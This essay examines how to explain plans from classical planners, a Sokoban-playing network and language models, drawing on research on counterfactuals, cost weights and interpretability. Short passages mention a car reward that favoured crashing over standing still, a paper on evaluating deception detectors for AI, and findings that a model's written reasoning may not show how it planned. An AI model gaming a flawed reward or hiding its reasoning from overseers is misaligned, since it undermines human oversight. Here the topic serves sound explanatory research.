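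Counterfactual explanations can give an answer at the level of the criterion or the planning model. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024), Korikov and Beck connected such explanations with inverse optimisation in 2021, for problems where only the criterion could change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) also allows changes to the constraints. In one of its examples, a region's officials ask why a depot went to another region instead of theirs.

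Making the foil as good as the original plan isn't enough, because a third plan may be better than both. Suppose an obstruction slowed the tunnel drive from base to site to 10 minutes but left the drive back at 4 minutes. The tunnel plan and the road plan would both take 27 minutes, but the robot could visit the lookout first and return through the tunnel, taking 22 minutes in total.

*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) deals with this problem in maps for robots and computer games. Its map of a university campus is divided into small areas of easy or hard terrain, and a metre of hard terrain costs eight times as much to cross as a metre of easy terrain. A user draws the path she expected, and the program looks for the fewest areas to relabel so that her path becomes the best one. In one example, the 14 areas that make up two staircases would have to be easy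 instead of hard.

The faster method starts with only the planner's own path as a rival. It finds the smallest change to the map that makes the user's path at least as good as every rival, plans again on the changed map, and adds any better path to the list of rivals. It repeats this until the user's path is the best or no change can make it so. For the staircases, this took half a second, compared with 49 minutes for a search adapted from model reconciliation. Some requests have no solution. For example, a long detour drawn by the user may not be the best path even if every area along it is easy.

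Brandão and colleagues compared these answers with a plain cost comparison, such as "path A takes 30 seconds and path B takes 35". Their 19 participants all had experience with planning algorithms. Before each explanation, they guessed which of two paths was faster, without knowing the speed for each type of terrain. Each person saw two of the three kinds of explanation, with six questions for each:

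| Explanation | Median share of correct guesses | Median rating for knowing what to change, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison | 0.65 | 3 |
| One smallest change to the map | 0.8 | 6 |
| All equally small changes | 0.65 | 5.5 |

This suggests that people learn less about the map from a plan's total cost than from the features behind that cost. The evidence is weak, though, because the study had only about a dozen people per explanation and no statistical test. The researchers suspect that a long list of changes, up to 27 for one question, overwhelmed people.

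*Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applied the method to driving in central London. The program can change road closures, one-way rules, speed limits and congestion. In one case, the program's explanation was that the user's route was not the fastest because Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way.

The smallest set of changes can also make an odd explanation. When a user asked why a route didn't pass through a certain point, a simple version of the program listed 11 sections of road that would have to be different. A more thorough search found that four changes were enough, but one of the resulting reasons was that the Strand, a major street, was "not closed to traffic". Closing the Strand would help make the user's route the fastest, but few drivers would consider that an explanation. The researchers didn't test these answers on users.

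### Who chose the weight?

An explanation such as "the energy saved is not worth the extra time" may depend on a default weight that nobody has thought about much, even though it sounds like a considered judgement. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually pick some weights, see how the system behaves and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this "educated guess" gives engineers a decision that belongs to the people affected, and that it may miss much better plans.

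There is good evidence that this happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour from numerical rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. At least one reward in the review scored a car higher for crashing halfway than for standing still. These papers weren't about the planners discussed so far, but Knox and colleagues point out that designing a planner's cost function is the same problem.

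Even specialists find it hard to turn a known preference into weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander so that it would land the way an expert preferred. Six saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's choices between pairs of landings. Programs trained with those six people's weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.042). The averages and errors reported for those five are consistent with one complete success and four complete failures. Both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

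A rough weight can still lead to good behaviour. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated people to do tasks such as pointing and found that a wide range of weights worked. One weight could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect, although too large a weight on effort made the simulated people fail at the task. The rescue robot's weight can also be rough, since every *w* from 0 up to 1 gives the tunnel plan.

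The objection is more serious for the explanation than for the plan. Suppose an engineer set *w* to 0.2 because the robot did well in tests, and nobody has reviewed it since. The explanation would correctly report how the planner compares time and energy. But if the base is short of charged batteries, the coordinator might prefer to wait six minutes to save six units. If she takes the explanation for an expert's opinion, she may defer to it even though nobody chose *w* with her situation in mind.

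It would help to state the weight as an exchange rate and say where it came from: "By default, the robot uses up to 5 extra units of energy to save a minute." The coordinator can then disagree with the rate without having to find fault with the route.

The people affected can also choose the weights beforehand. Garlan describes a tool, developed with Rebekka Wohlrab, in which each person compares qualities such as speed, safety and energy use two at a time. The tool checks whether each person's comparisons are consistent and suggests where people could compromise if they disagree.

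A planner can also ask about particular trade-offs instead of weights. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a travel assistant that doesn't know the user's weights. It asks the user to judge up to five pairs of plans, to find out which conditions they would relax for a plan that is better in another respect. To choose a route, the rescue robot's program would need to ask only whether the coordinator would accept six more minutes to save six units. If she would, the robot should take the road.

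## Is an explanation by cost or time mechanistic, and when must the search be explained?

If the coordinator asks why the robot didn't take the road, "the tunnel is quicker" can be a complete answer. Miller suggested that such questions, which may depend on cost or time, require mechanistic explanations, and he put the planning algorithm at the mechanistic level. If so, a program has to examine the planning algorithm to answer her. But the program may need only the task and the travel times if the optimisation criterion belongs at another level.

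### Four places to put the criterion

The optimisation criterion can arguably be counted as part of the mechanism, as Miller does in his example of the rescue planner. A planner that minimises time adds up the minutes of each partial plan and sets aside those that can't be the fastest, so the criterion helps to produce the plan, as an efficient cause should. But the same line, "minimise total time", can be given to planners that search in completely different ways, and some of them don't use it.

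Later in the same paper, Miller compares a planner's tendency to minimise cost with a "personality trait", because it stays the same whatever the plan or goal. Other planners might avoid risk or try to accommodate the people they work with. The comparison fits a robot whose engineers set the optimisation criterion once, but not one whose users choose each day whether to save time or energy.

Krarup and colleagues specify the criterion alongside the goal, as PDDL does. They define it as a function M that gives every plan a number, separate from the "planning capability" the planner uses to find plans. This lets anyone calculate M for the tunnel plan and the road plan, and compare 21 with 27, without running a planner.

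Still, a criterion such as "minimise time" can be a bad choice, but it can't be false in the way that a claim about the world, such as "the tunnel is open", can be.

The criterion also resembles a goal, since both express what somebody wants. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) describes symbolic goals and numerical functions as two ways to encode what guides an agent's decisions. A goal gives a chain of actions an end point, while a function of weighted features shows how a plan handles trade-offs. An agent can use both, and Langley mentions a design that attaches functions to goals and uses their weighted sum to plan.

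A time limit turns the criterion into a goal. The tunnel plan meets the condition "finish within 25 minutes", and the road plan doesn't. Nobody can tell from a plan alone whether it satisfies "finish as fast as possible", because that depends on whether any other plan is faster.

Each classification partly fits the criterion, but none fits well enough to make a separate level unnecessary. Miller's two answers also conflict, which affects what explanation a program should give.

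### Is "it was quicker" a reason or a trait?

Miller takes the idea of a trait from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour. Malle (2000), in *F.EX*, gives researchers a procedure for sorting these explanations:

1. If the explainer thinks the behaviour was unintentional, the explanation cites a cause. Anne yawned because she hadn't slept enough.
2. If the behaviour was intentional and the explanation covers only how the person managed it, it cites an enabling factor. Phoebe finished her work because she drank a lot of coffee.
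3. If the explanation also covers why the person formed the intention, the researcher asks whether the person had its content in mind at the time. If so, it cites a reason. If not, it cites the causal history of the reasons, which includes personality, mood and upbringing.

Malle's examples suggest that "it had lower cost" is a reason, although Miller calls it a causal-history explanation. When Anne refuses a salesman's offer, "because she was in a bad mood" is causal history, but "because it was too high" is a reason, since she was presumably thinking about the price. Malle also counts "because I was in a hurry" as a reason for speeding, because it implies a desire to arrive quickly.

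A planner has no mind, but the closest equivalent to having a fact in mind is using it in the computation that makes a choice. By that standard, "the road plan takes six minutes longer" is like a reason, if the planner compared the times, while "the planner always minimises time" is more like a trait. Malle suggests checking for a reason by adding "and that was her reason for choosing to", followed by the action. "The road was slower, and that was the robot's reason for choosing the tunnel" passes this check, but "The robot is a time-minimiser, and that was its reason for choosing the tunnel" sounds wrong.

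So Miller's label fits the planner's general policy but not the comparison of two routes. Winikoff and colleagues also follow Malle, but they treat preferences about price, quality and distance as valuings, which are a type of reason. Malle's scheme does give Miller's label some support, since Malle usually codes a lasting fondness for someone as causal history unless the agent probably considered it when deciding.

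The wording could affect how people see the robot. According to Miller, causal-history explanations can make an agent look less rational and less in control than reasons do. "It always goes for speed" might sound like a quirk, whereas "the road takes six minutes longer" gives the coordinator a reason to weigh.

A reason also explains a choice only if the agent took it into account. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) gives the example of Anne inviting Ben to dinner because he helped her paint her room. The explanation makes no sense if Anne didn't know that he had helped. Similarly, "the planner chose the tunnel because it was quicker" is wrong if the planner never compared the times, even if the tunnel is quicker.

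### What would a mechanistic explanation look like?

Philosophers of science usually mean more by "mechanism" than a cause. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) is that a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation, someone who asks for a mechanism wants at least some of the details between cause and effect.

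"The tunnel was quicker" doesn't name any parts of the planner or describe what they do, so it doesn't meet this standard. The following explanation does. The planner keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest total, which is the minutes used so far plus a minimum estimate of the minutes still needed. The partial plan that took the road had used 11 minutes to reach the site and needed at least 15 more for the photo and the trip home, for a total of 26. The planner therefore completed the 21-minute tunnel plan without returning to the road plan.

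This could help a developer, but most coordinators would learn less from it than from "27 minutes instead of 21".

A looser sense of "mechanistic" is more favourable to Miller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explaining a thing's causal history from explaining its inner workings. For example, we can explain why a balloon expanded by saying that somebody heated it (its causal history) or that the molecules inside sped up and hit the rubber harder (its inner workings). Naming a single factor that made the difference can be enough for a causal history, just as smoking can explain a case of lung cancer without describing how smoke damages cells. "It was quicker" can explain a choice of route in this way.

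This may be closer to what Miller meant, since he equates mechanistic explanations with efficient causes. In that sense his suggestion is reasonable. But he also puts the algorithm at this level, so a reader could easily make the mistake of thinking that every question about cost or time calls for an account of the algorithm. Philosophers also disagree about whether citing an agent's goals and intentions is just another way of citing causes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many supporters of mechanistic explanation hope to show that it is, while others think such explanations also show how a choice makes rational sense.

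Neither sense covers an explanation that only repeats the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a powder said to cause hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power. "The robot took the quickest route because it likes quick routes" is just as empty if the only evidence that it likes them is the routes it takes. The explanation becomes informative if someone has found the time criterion in the problem file and knows that the planner uses it.

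### Change one thing and run the planner again

On one influential view of causation, A causes B if changing A would be a way to change B. This suggests testing explanations of plans by changing one part of the planning system, leaving the rest alone and seeing what the robot does. The test works whatever one calls the levels. The first row of the table shows the original task, with all three goals, a 30-unit battery and a planner that guarantees the fastest plan.

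| Change | Level | Resulting plan | Minutes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Tunnel to the site, then lookout and base | 21 | 16 |
| Remove the kit goal | Goal | Straight to the lookout and back | 18 | 10 |
| Fit a 12-unit battery | Planning model | Road to the site, then lookout and base | 27 | 10 |
| Rank plans by energy | Criterion | Road to the site, then lookout and base | 27 | 10 |
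| Use another planner that guarantees the fastest plan | Search | Tunnel to the site, then lookout and base | 21 | 16 |

Changing the goal, the planning model or the criterion changes the plan, so all three help to explain it. But removing the kit goal only removes the robot's reason to visit the site, and doesn't make it take the road. To explain why the robot took the tunnel rather than the road, the program should look for changes that switch the robot's route to the road. The smaller battery and the energy criterion both do this. The full answer is that the battery has enough energy for the tunnel and the planner ranks plans by time. The program can leave out whichever part the coordinator already knows.

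This also counts against Miller's claim that such questions "require" mechanistic explanations. If the robot has a 12-unit battery and someone asks why it took the road rather than the tunnel, we can answer from the planning model that the tunnel plan needs 16 units.

The last row is the best argument for keeping the criterion separate from the search. Only one plan takes 21 minutes, so every planner that guarantees the fastest plan must return it, whatever the other details of its algorithm.

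The test can also expose a false explanation. Suppose a planner ignores the criterion and takes whichever route to the site comes first in the file. The robot still drives through the tunnel if an engineer changes "minimise time" to "minimise energy", but it takes the road if she lists the road first. The planner chose the tunnel because it was listed first, not because it is quicker.

Langley thinks that only genuine accounts of why an agent acted should count as explanations, not plausible stories made up afterwards. *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 workshop paper on BDI agents, raises a related concern about some earlier explanation systems, which use separate machinery running alongside the agent. Miller is more permissive and recommends giving an agent a separate, simpler model of its own decision-making for explanations, even if it is only an approximation. Langley's and Miller's views are compatible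 if somebody checks the approximation against the planner, and changing one thing at a time is a good way to do that.

Sometimes a single change isn't enough to alter the plan. If the robot has a 12-unit battery and ranks plans by energy, it takes the road. It still takes the road if an engineer only fits the larger battery or only switches the criterion to time, because the other factor still rules out the tunnel. The robot takes the tunnel only if both change, so a program that tried one change at a time would wrongly report that neither factor mattered.

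The test also assumes that the planner would do the same thing again if nothing changed. Fox and colleagues say that most planners choose deterministically. For a planner that chooses randomly or works under a time limit, the program would have to run each version several times.

### When only the search explains the plan

Now suppose that the planner stops at the first valid plan it finds, and that this is the 22-minute plan of visiting the lookout first and coming home through the tunnel. The coordinator asks why the robot went to the lookout first, and most of the levels can't tell her:

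- Goal: the robot has to deliver the kit and take the photo, but it can do so in either order.
- Planning model: both orders are possible.
- Criterion: going to the site first is faster and also uses one unit less energy.
- Search: the planner stopped at its first plan, which happened to begin with the lookout.

Telling her more about the roads or the battery won't help if she already has the facts right. Chakraborti and colleagues define the purpose of an explanation as establishing that a plan has some desired property, such as being optimal. An honest explanation can't establish optimality here, because the plan isn't optimal.

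A planner could arrive at this plan using a simple heuristic. Suppose it judges each option only by the exact number of actions still needed afterwards, regardless of how many minutes they take. Once the kit is on board, driving to the lookout leaves four actions: take the photo, drive to the site, drop the kit and drive home. Driving to the site also leaves four, whether the robot uses the tunnel or the road. The planner breaks the tie by taking the first option in the file, which is the lookout. On the way home, the tunnel and the road also tie, and the tunnel happens to come first in the file.

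Changing one thing at a time also helps to explain the search. If an engineer moves the tunnel to the top of the file, the same planner finds the 21-minute plan. If the planner instead keeps searching until it can guarantee the fastest plan, it finds that plan whatever the order of the file. Both changes help to explain the extra minute, but the coordinator will probably care more about the stopping rule, because she can ask for a longer search.

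Replanning with the coordinator's preferred order would also find the 21-minute plan, but it wouldn't explain why the planner returned the worse one. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process.

When plans tie on the criterion, only the search can explain the choice between them. The search also matters when a planner optimises something other than what the user asked about. Fox and colleagues wrote in 2017 that several planners for tasks with time and numeric quantities could minimise total time, but almost none could minimise anything else, such as total cost. They suggest using VAL, a program that checks plans, to score the planner's plan and the user's alternative on the measure the user cares about. The scores show which plan is better on that measure, but the planner didn't choose its plan for that reason. The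 program should say something like: "The planner looked for a fast plan. This one also happens to use less energy than yours."

When the planner returns no plan, the user needs to know whether it proved the task impossible or ran out of time. Fox and colleagues say that planners are typically not very good at proving impossibility, and that turning an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument is extremely hard. Chakraborti and colleagues describe certificates that prove a task impossible by capturing every state the agent could reach. These can be too complicated to be of much use to ordinary users, but they can help those who write planning models or algorithms find errors.

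### Heuristic values and search trees

If the coordinator asks why the robot went to the lookout first, "both options had a heuristic value of four" is an accurate but poor answer. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the task, and that solution is called a relaxed plan. Fox and colleagues argue that the terms "heuristic distance" and "relaxed plan" are the wrong vocabulary for explaining a planner to a person. They accept a difference in heuristic values as an explanation only if the program translates it into something more informative.

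Such a translation is sometimes possible. Fox and colleagues mention that users may ask whether ten more minutes of planning would produce a significantly better plan. The robot's photo trip alone takes 18 minutes, so no plan can be shorter than that. A program can use this limit to show the coordinator that a longer search would shorten the 22-minute plan by at most four minutes. The 18 minutes are a heuristic estimate, but she doesn't need to know the term to decide whether to wait.

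Developers can look at the search itself. Krarup and colleagues and Chakraborti and colleagues both point to an interactive tool by Magnaguagno and colleagues that displays a planner's search tree, in which each branch is a different sequence of actions. For the 22-minute plan, it could show that the planner followed the branch to the lookout and never explored the one through the tunnel. A developer who saw this would know to check how the planner breaks ties.

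A search tree is much less useful to somebody who doesn't know how planners work. Miller distinguishes finding the causes of a decision from explaining it, and warns that showing people a causal chain doesn't necessarily explain anything to them. The tree's size is also a problem. With three options at each of six steps, a complete tree has 3⁶ = 729 end points, and real planning tasks are far larger.

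According to Langley, a program would instead have to record, while it plans, the options it considered and why it favoured one of them. When someone asks a question, it should find the relevant part of the record and report only what the answer needs. For the coordinator, one choice from the search would be enough: "The planner didn't compare travel times when it chose between the lookout and the site. It stopped at the first plan it found, and going to the site first would save a minute."

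### Who needs to know about the search?

Chakraborti and colleagues reserve explanations of the algorithm for algorithm designers. This is sensible for search trees and heuristic values, but too strict for explanations of the search in general.

People who write planning models need to know whether the planner uses the criterion. Otherwise, an engineer who wants the robot to save energy could spend days correcting the energy figures for each drive when the planner uses only time. If the planner finds no plan, then before looking for a mistake in the model, she also needs to know whether the planner ran out of memory.

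End users need much less explanation of the search, and often none. If the planner guarantees the fastest plan and no other plan is as fast, the coordinator can understand why the plan uses the tunnel without hearing about the search. Without that guarantee, the program should disclose this whenever it justifies a plan by its cost or time, along with whether a longer search might find a better one. She can then decide whether a possible improvement is worth the wait, and may choose not to wait if someone at the site needs the first-aid kit.

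## Do the levels survive when the planner is a neural network?

The rescue robot's planner receives its goal, planning model and optimisation criterion as text, so a program that explains its plans can look them up. A neural network has no such text inside it. It consists of a great many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. If a trained network comes up with a plan, researchers have to infer what the plan was for and why it beat the alternatives. Something could still play each part:

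| Part | Classical planner | Network trained on a game | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A condition in the problem file | Whatever training rewarded | The prompt, and habits from training |
| Planning model | Actions, objects and starting state | Learned predictions of what each move does | The situation in the prompt, and learned predictions |
| Criterion | The metric | Learned trade-offs | The prompt, and learned trade-offs |
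| Search | The planner's algorithm | The network's computation before each move | Computation before each word, and any written reasoning |

A reward is weaker evidence of what a planner computes than a line in a problem file. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the finished network can play without receiving any. That training rewarded a behaviour therefore explains how the network came to behave that way, but doesn't show what it computes now.

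### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by "model-free" reinforcement learning, which means nobody gave it a planning model or a search procedure. It has three layers, each of which runs three times before every move and stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

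Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while playing. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. On new levels, the probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

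When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, as one would expect if the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern their probe had learned for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading along the long route at its start. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

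| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on a plan it has already formed, although the result for boxes in the first layer is not far above the result for random patterns. It doesn't show why the network normally prefers the short route. The probes recover the equivalent of a classical planner's output, but identifying the goal, planning model and criterion behind that output requires separate evidence.

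### Walls, pushes and targets

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for that evidence in the weights of a network with the same design. They inspected its 96 channels by hand, where a channel holds one number for each square in one layer. In 59 of them, a high value on a square meant that a box or the player would later leave that square in a particular direction. Wiping what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's solve rate by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the other 37 channels.

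The weights between these channels contain part of a planning model. If the network plans to push a box to the right, the weights pass the activity to the next square, where the box would end up. Walls produce negative activity, which stops the route. This negative activity spreads back along the route and weakens it, so another route can replace it.

In one game level, a planned route ran into a wall, and the network would normally have backtracked. The researchers turned the negative activity near the wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. This result belongs to the level of the planning model. The intervention resembles deleting a wall from a problem file, except that the wall was still on the board.

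However, the same weights also carry out the search. PDDL separates the description of actions from any advice on how to find a plan, but this network's weights encode where a push leads and extend the route in one operation. An engineer therefore couldn't replace the network's search and keep its planning model.

The goal is even less separate. Some channels mark the targets, and other weights start new routes there, which is how the targets influence the plan. So the network seems to have no stored condition, "every box is on a target", to check a finished plan against.

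### Does the network prefer short routes?

In training, the network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. It usually takes the shorter of two routes, so "because that way takes fewer moves" looks like a good explanation of its choice at the level of the optimisation criterion.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network doesn't choose this way. If it weighed the number of moves, the activity along a long route would be weaker, but it isn't. Routes grow only a few squares at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a target first. That route then suppresses the others.

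To test this, the researchers took a level with routes of 13 and 7 moves and wrote both into the network's activations, each with two squares missing. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activity because of how the weights extend straight lines. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

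"It takes fewer moves" is therefore true of the route and describes what training rewarded, but it doesn't explain how the network chose. The accurate explanation describes the search, and is much like the one for a classical planner that stops at the first valid plan it finds. The test used one specially built level and a starting state that would hardly arise in normal play. Route length may still matter elsewhere in the network, since the researchers think the network probably counts the squares on its planned routes when it estimates future reward.

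Some of the network's moves can't be explained by their effect on the board. It sometimes walks in circles at the start of a Sokoban level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that this gives it extra computing time before it pushes a box. A causal chain from these moves to the goal would be misleading, because the player could skip the circle and still carry out the rest of the plan.

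Sokoban is an unusually favourable case, because the network's internal grids match the board. Four other independently trained networks with the same design developed similar channels and connections. Even in this case, the researchers can't yet say when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change in an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

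Language models have no board inside them and write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can still choose a rhyme before it writes the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the evidence on whether the model plans its rhymes. At the line break, before the second line began, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers associate with one concept. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and activated one for "green", the last word was affected only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases.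 The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes.

The planned word works like a goal, since it is a condition on how the line must end. We can therefore explain why the model wrote "starving" in the same way as we explain why the robot loaded the kit, by saying that the word prepares for "rabbit". But the prompt didn't specify "rabbit". The model itself selected that goal over "habit", presumably partly because the first line mentions a carrot.

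Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word in the activations isn't enough to show planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next either way. They require the representation both to cause the later word (forward planning) and to shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

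The simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Among the Qwen-3 models tested, the one with 14 billion parameters (weights) usually got this right, and the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five often corrected models that had got it wrong. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

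Other studies of open models also give mixed results:

- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme. They did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and in Google's Gemma 3 models this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.
- Jacopin repeated the intervention on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. It worked just before the rhyme itself, and changes at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. In one test they made the chosen word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples.

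Jacopin thinks this limits where the finding applies but doesn't refute it, which seems right given how small the models were. So the explanation "it was leading up to the rhyme" may be true of one language model and false of another that writes an equally good couplet.

People also can't simply read the plan in a model's written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model can plan without putting the plan into words, so the text may not show how the model produced it.

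### A goal in the prompt

A language-model agent, which acts in an environment instead of only writing text, usually receives its goal in the prompt, so its goal seems as easy to look up as a classical planner's. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far the prompt explains what such an agent does. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk through grid mazes to a goal square.

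When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

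The goal in the prompt can't explain these detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, "it was heading for the goal square" would only partly explain the agent's route, even though the prompt gave it no other goal.

They also used probes to reconstruct the agent's internal representation of the maze. The probes identified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but they often missed walls. About 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Errors in the planning model could explain those moves, because the agent may have been pursuing the right goal but mistaken about where it was.

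This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some wrong moves will look right by chance on an inaccurate map, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5). Altering the activations in a single layer where the probes had read them didn't change what the agent did. Its behaviour changed only when all layers were altered at once, either in the text of the maze or just before the move. So the agent's activations contain a rough map, but unlike the Sokoban study, this study doesn't show that the agent acts on what the probes found.

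The same is true of the agent's plan. A probe predicted the next move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases before the model wrote out its reasoning and in 66.5 per cent afterwards. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in at most 7 per cent of cases. Guessing at random would give a figure of 0.1 per cent, but that is a weak baseline because an agent in these mazes often takes several steps in the same direction.

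### Is the goal in the network or in the eye of the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One definition they criticise is by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system pursues a goal to the extent that one could predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze runs to a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and all of these goals predict the same run.

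Looking inside the mouse may not show which goal it has either. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow might still reliably find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

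The objection also applies to the Sokoban network. Boxes appear in its input as brown pixels and targets as red ones, so "put the boxes on the targets" and "put brown on red" fit all its behaviour in training equally well. The rescue robot's planner doesn't have this ambiguity, because the problem file defines its goal.

Observers may be unsure of a language model's beliefs as well as its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out from its behaviour what it believes. Nobody has an equally safe guess about what drives a language model, if anything does. A wrong turn in a maze could come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is, or from pursuing keys instead.

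Parts of this case have good replies. The failure to read tasks from weights is weak evidence because, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. The Sokoban researchers had more success by also watching activations during play, and they found similar structures in five separately trained networks. Differences in how networks work internally are therefore not always an obstacle, at least among networks with the same design.

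Experiments can also distinguish between goals that look alike in training. For example, an experimenter could recolour the Sokoban targets or put a yellow sponge in the mouse's maze. Such tests will never rule out every alternative, but most explanations don't require that. Whether a trained robot is delivering "the first-aid kit" or "the red box" only matters to the coordinator if the base has a second red box.

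Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather observe systems in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them. That may be enough to find out whether a system is safe to use, but it is less helpful for explaining why the system did something, because most such explanations mention a goal or preference.

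### Marr's levels for language models

Marr's levels avoid some of this trouble because they start from the problem that a system solves, which need not be anything the system wants. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them as follows:

- The computational level covers the training objective, which for a language model is mainly to predict the next token.
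- The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that the model has learned.
- The implementation level covers the artificial neurons and the connections between them.

The training objective can explain behaviour that no goal in the prompt would. Ku and colleagues report that the 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29. The likely reason is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text. The useless keys may be a similar case.

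The top, computational level of the robot's planner describes the step from today's task to a plan. For a language model used as a planner, it could describe that step or the prediction of text, and the two can require different answers. Many models are also trained further, for example on human ratings of their replies, which adds another objective.

Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the distinction between the algorithmic and implementation levels. The Sokoban network also blurs the distinction between the computational and algorithmic levels, since its preference for short routes belongs to the first if judged by its effect and to the second if judged by its cause. The levels are still useful as separate questions, but the answers to two of them may describe the same weights.

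People who can't see inside the model can still test its explanation by changing one thing and having it plan again. If a language model routes the rescue robot through the tunnel and gives saving time as the reason, the coordinator can change "fastest" to "least energy" in the prompt and see whether the route changes.
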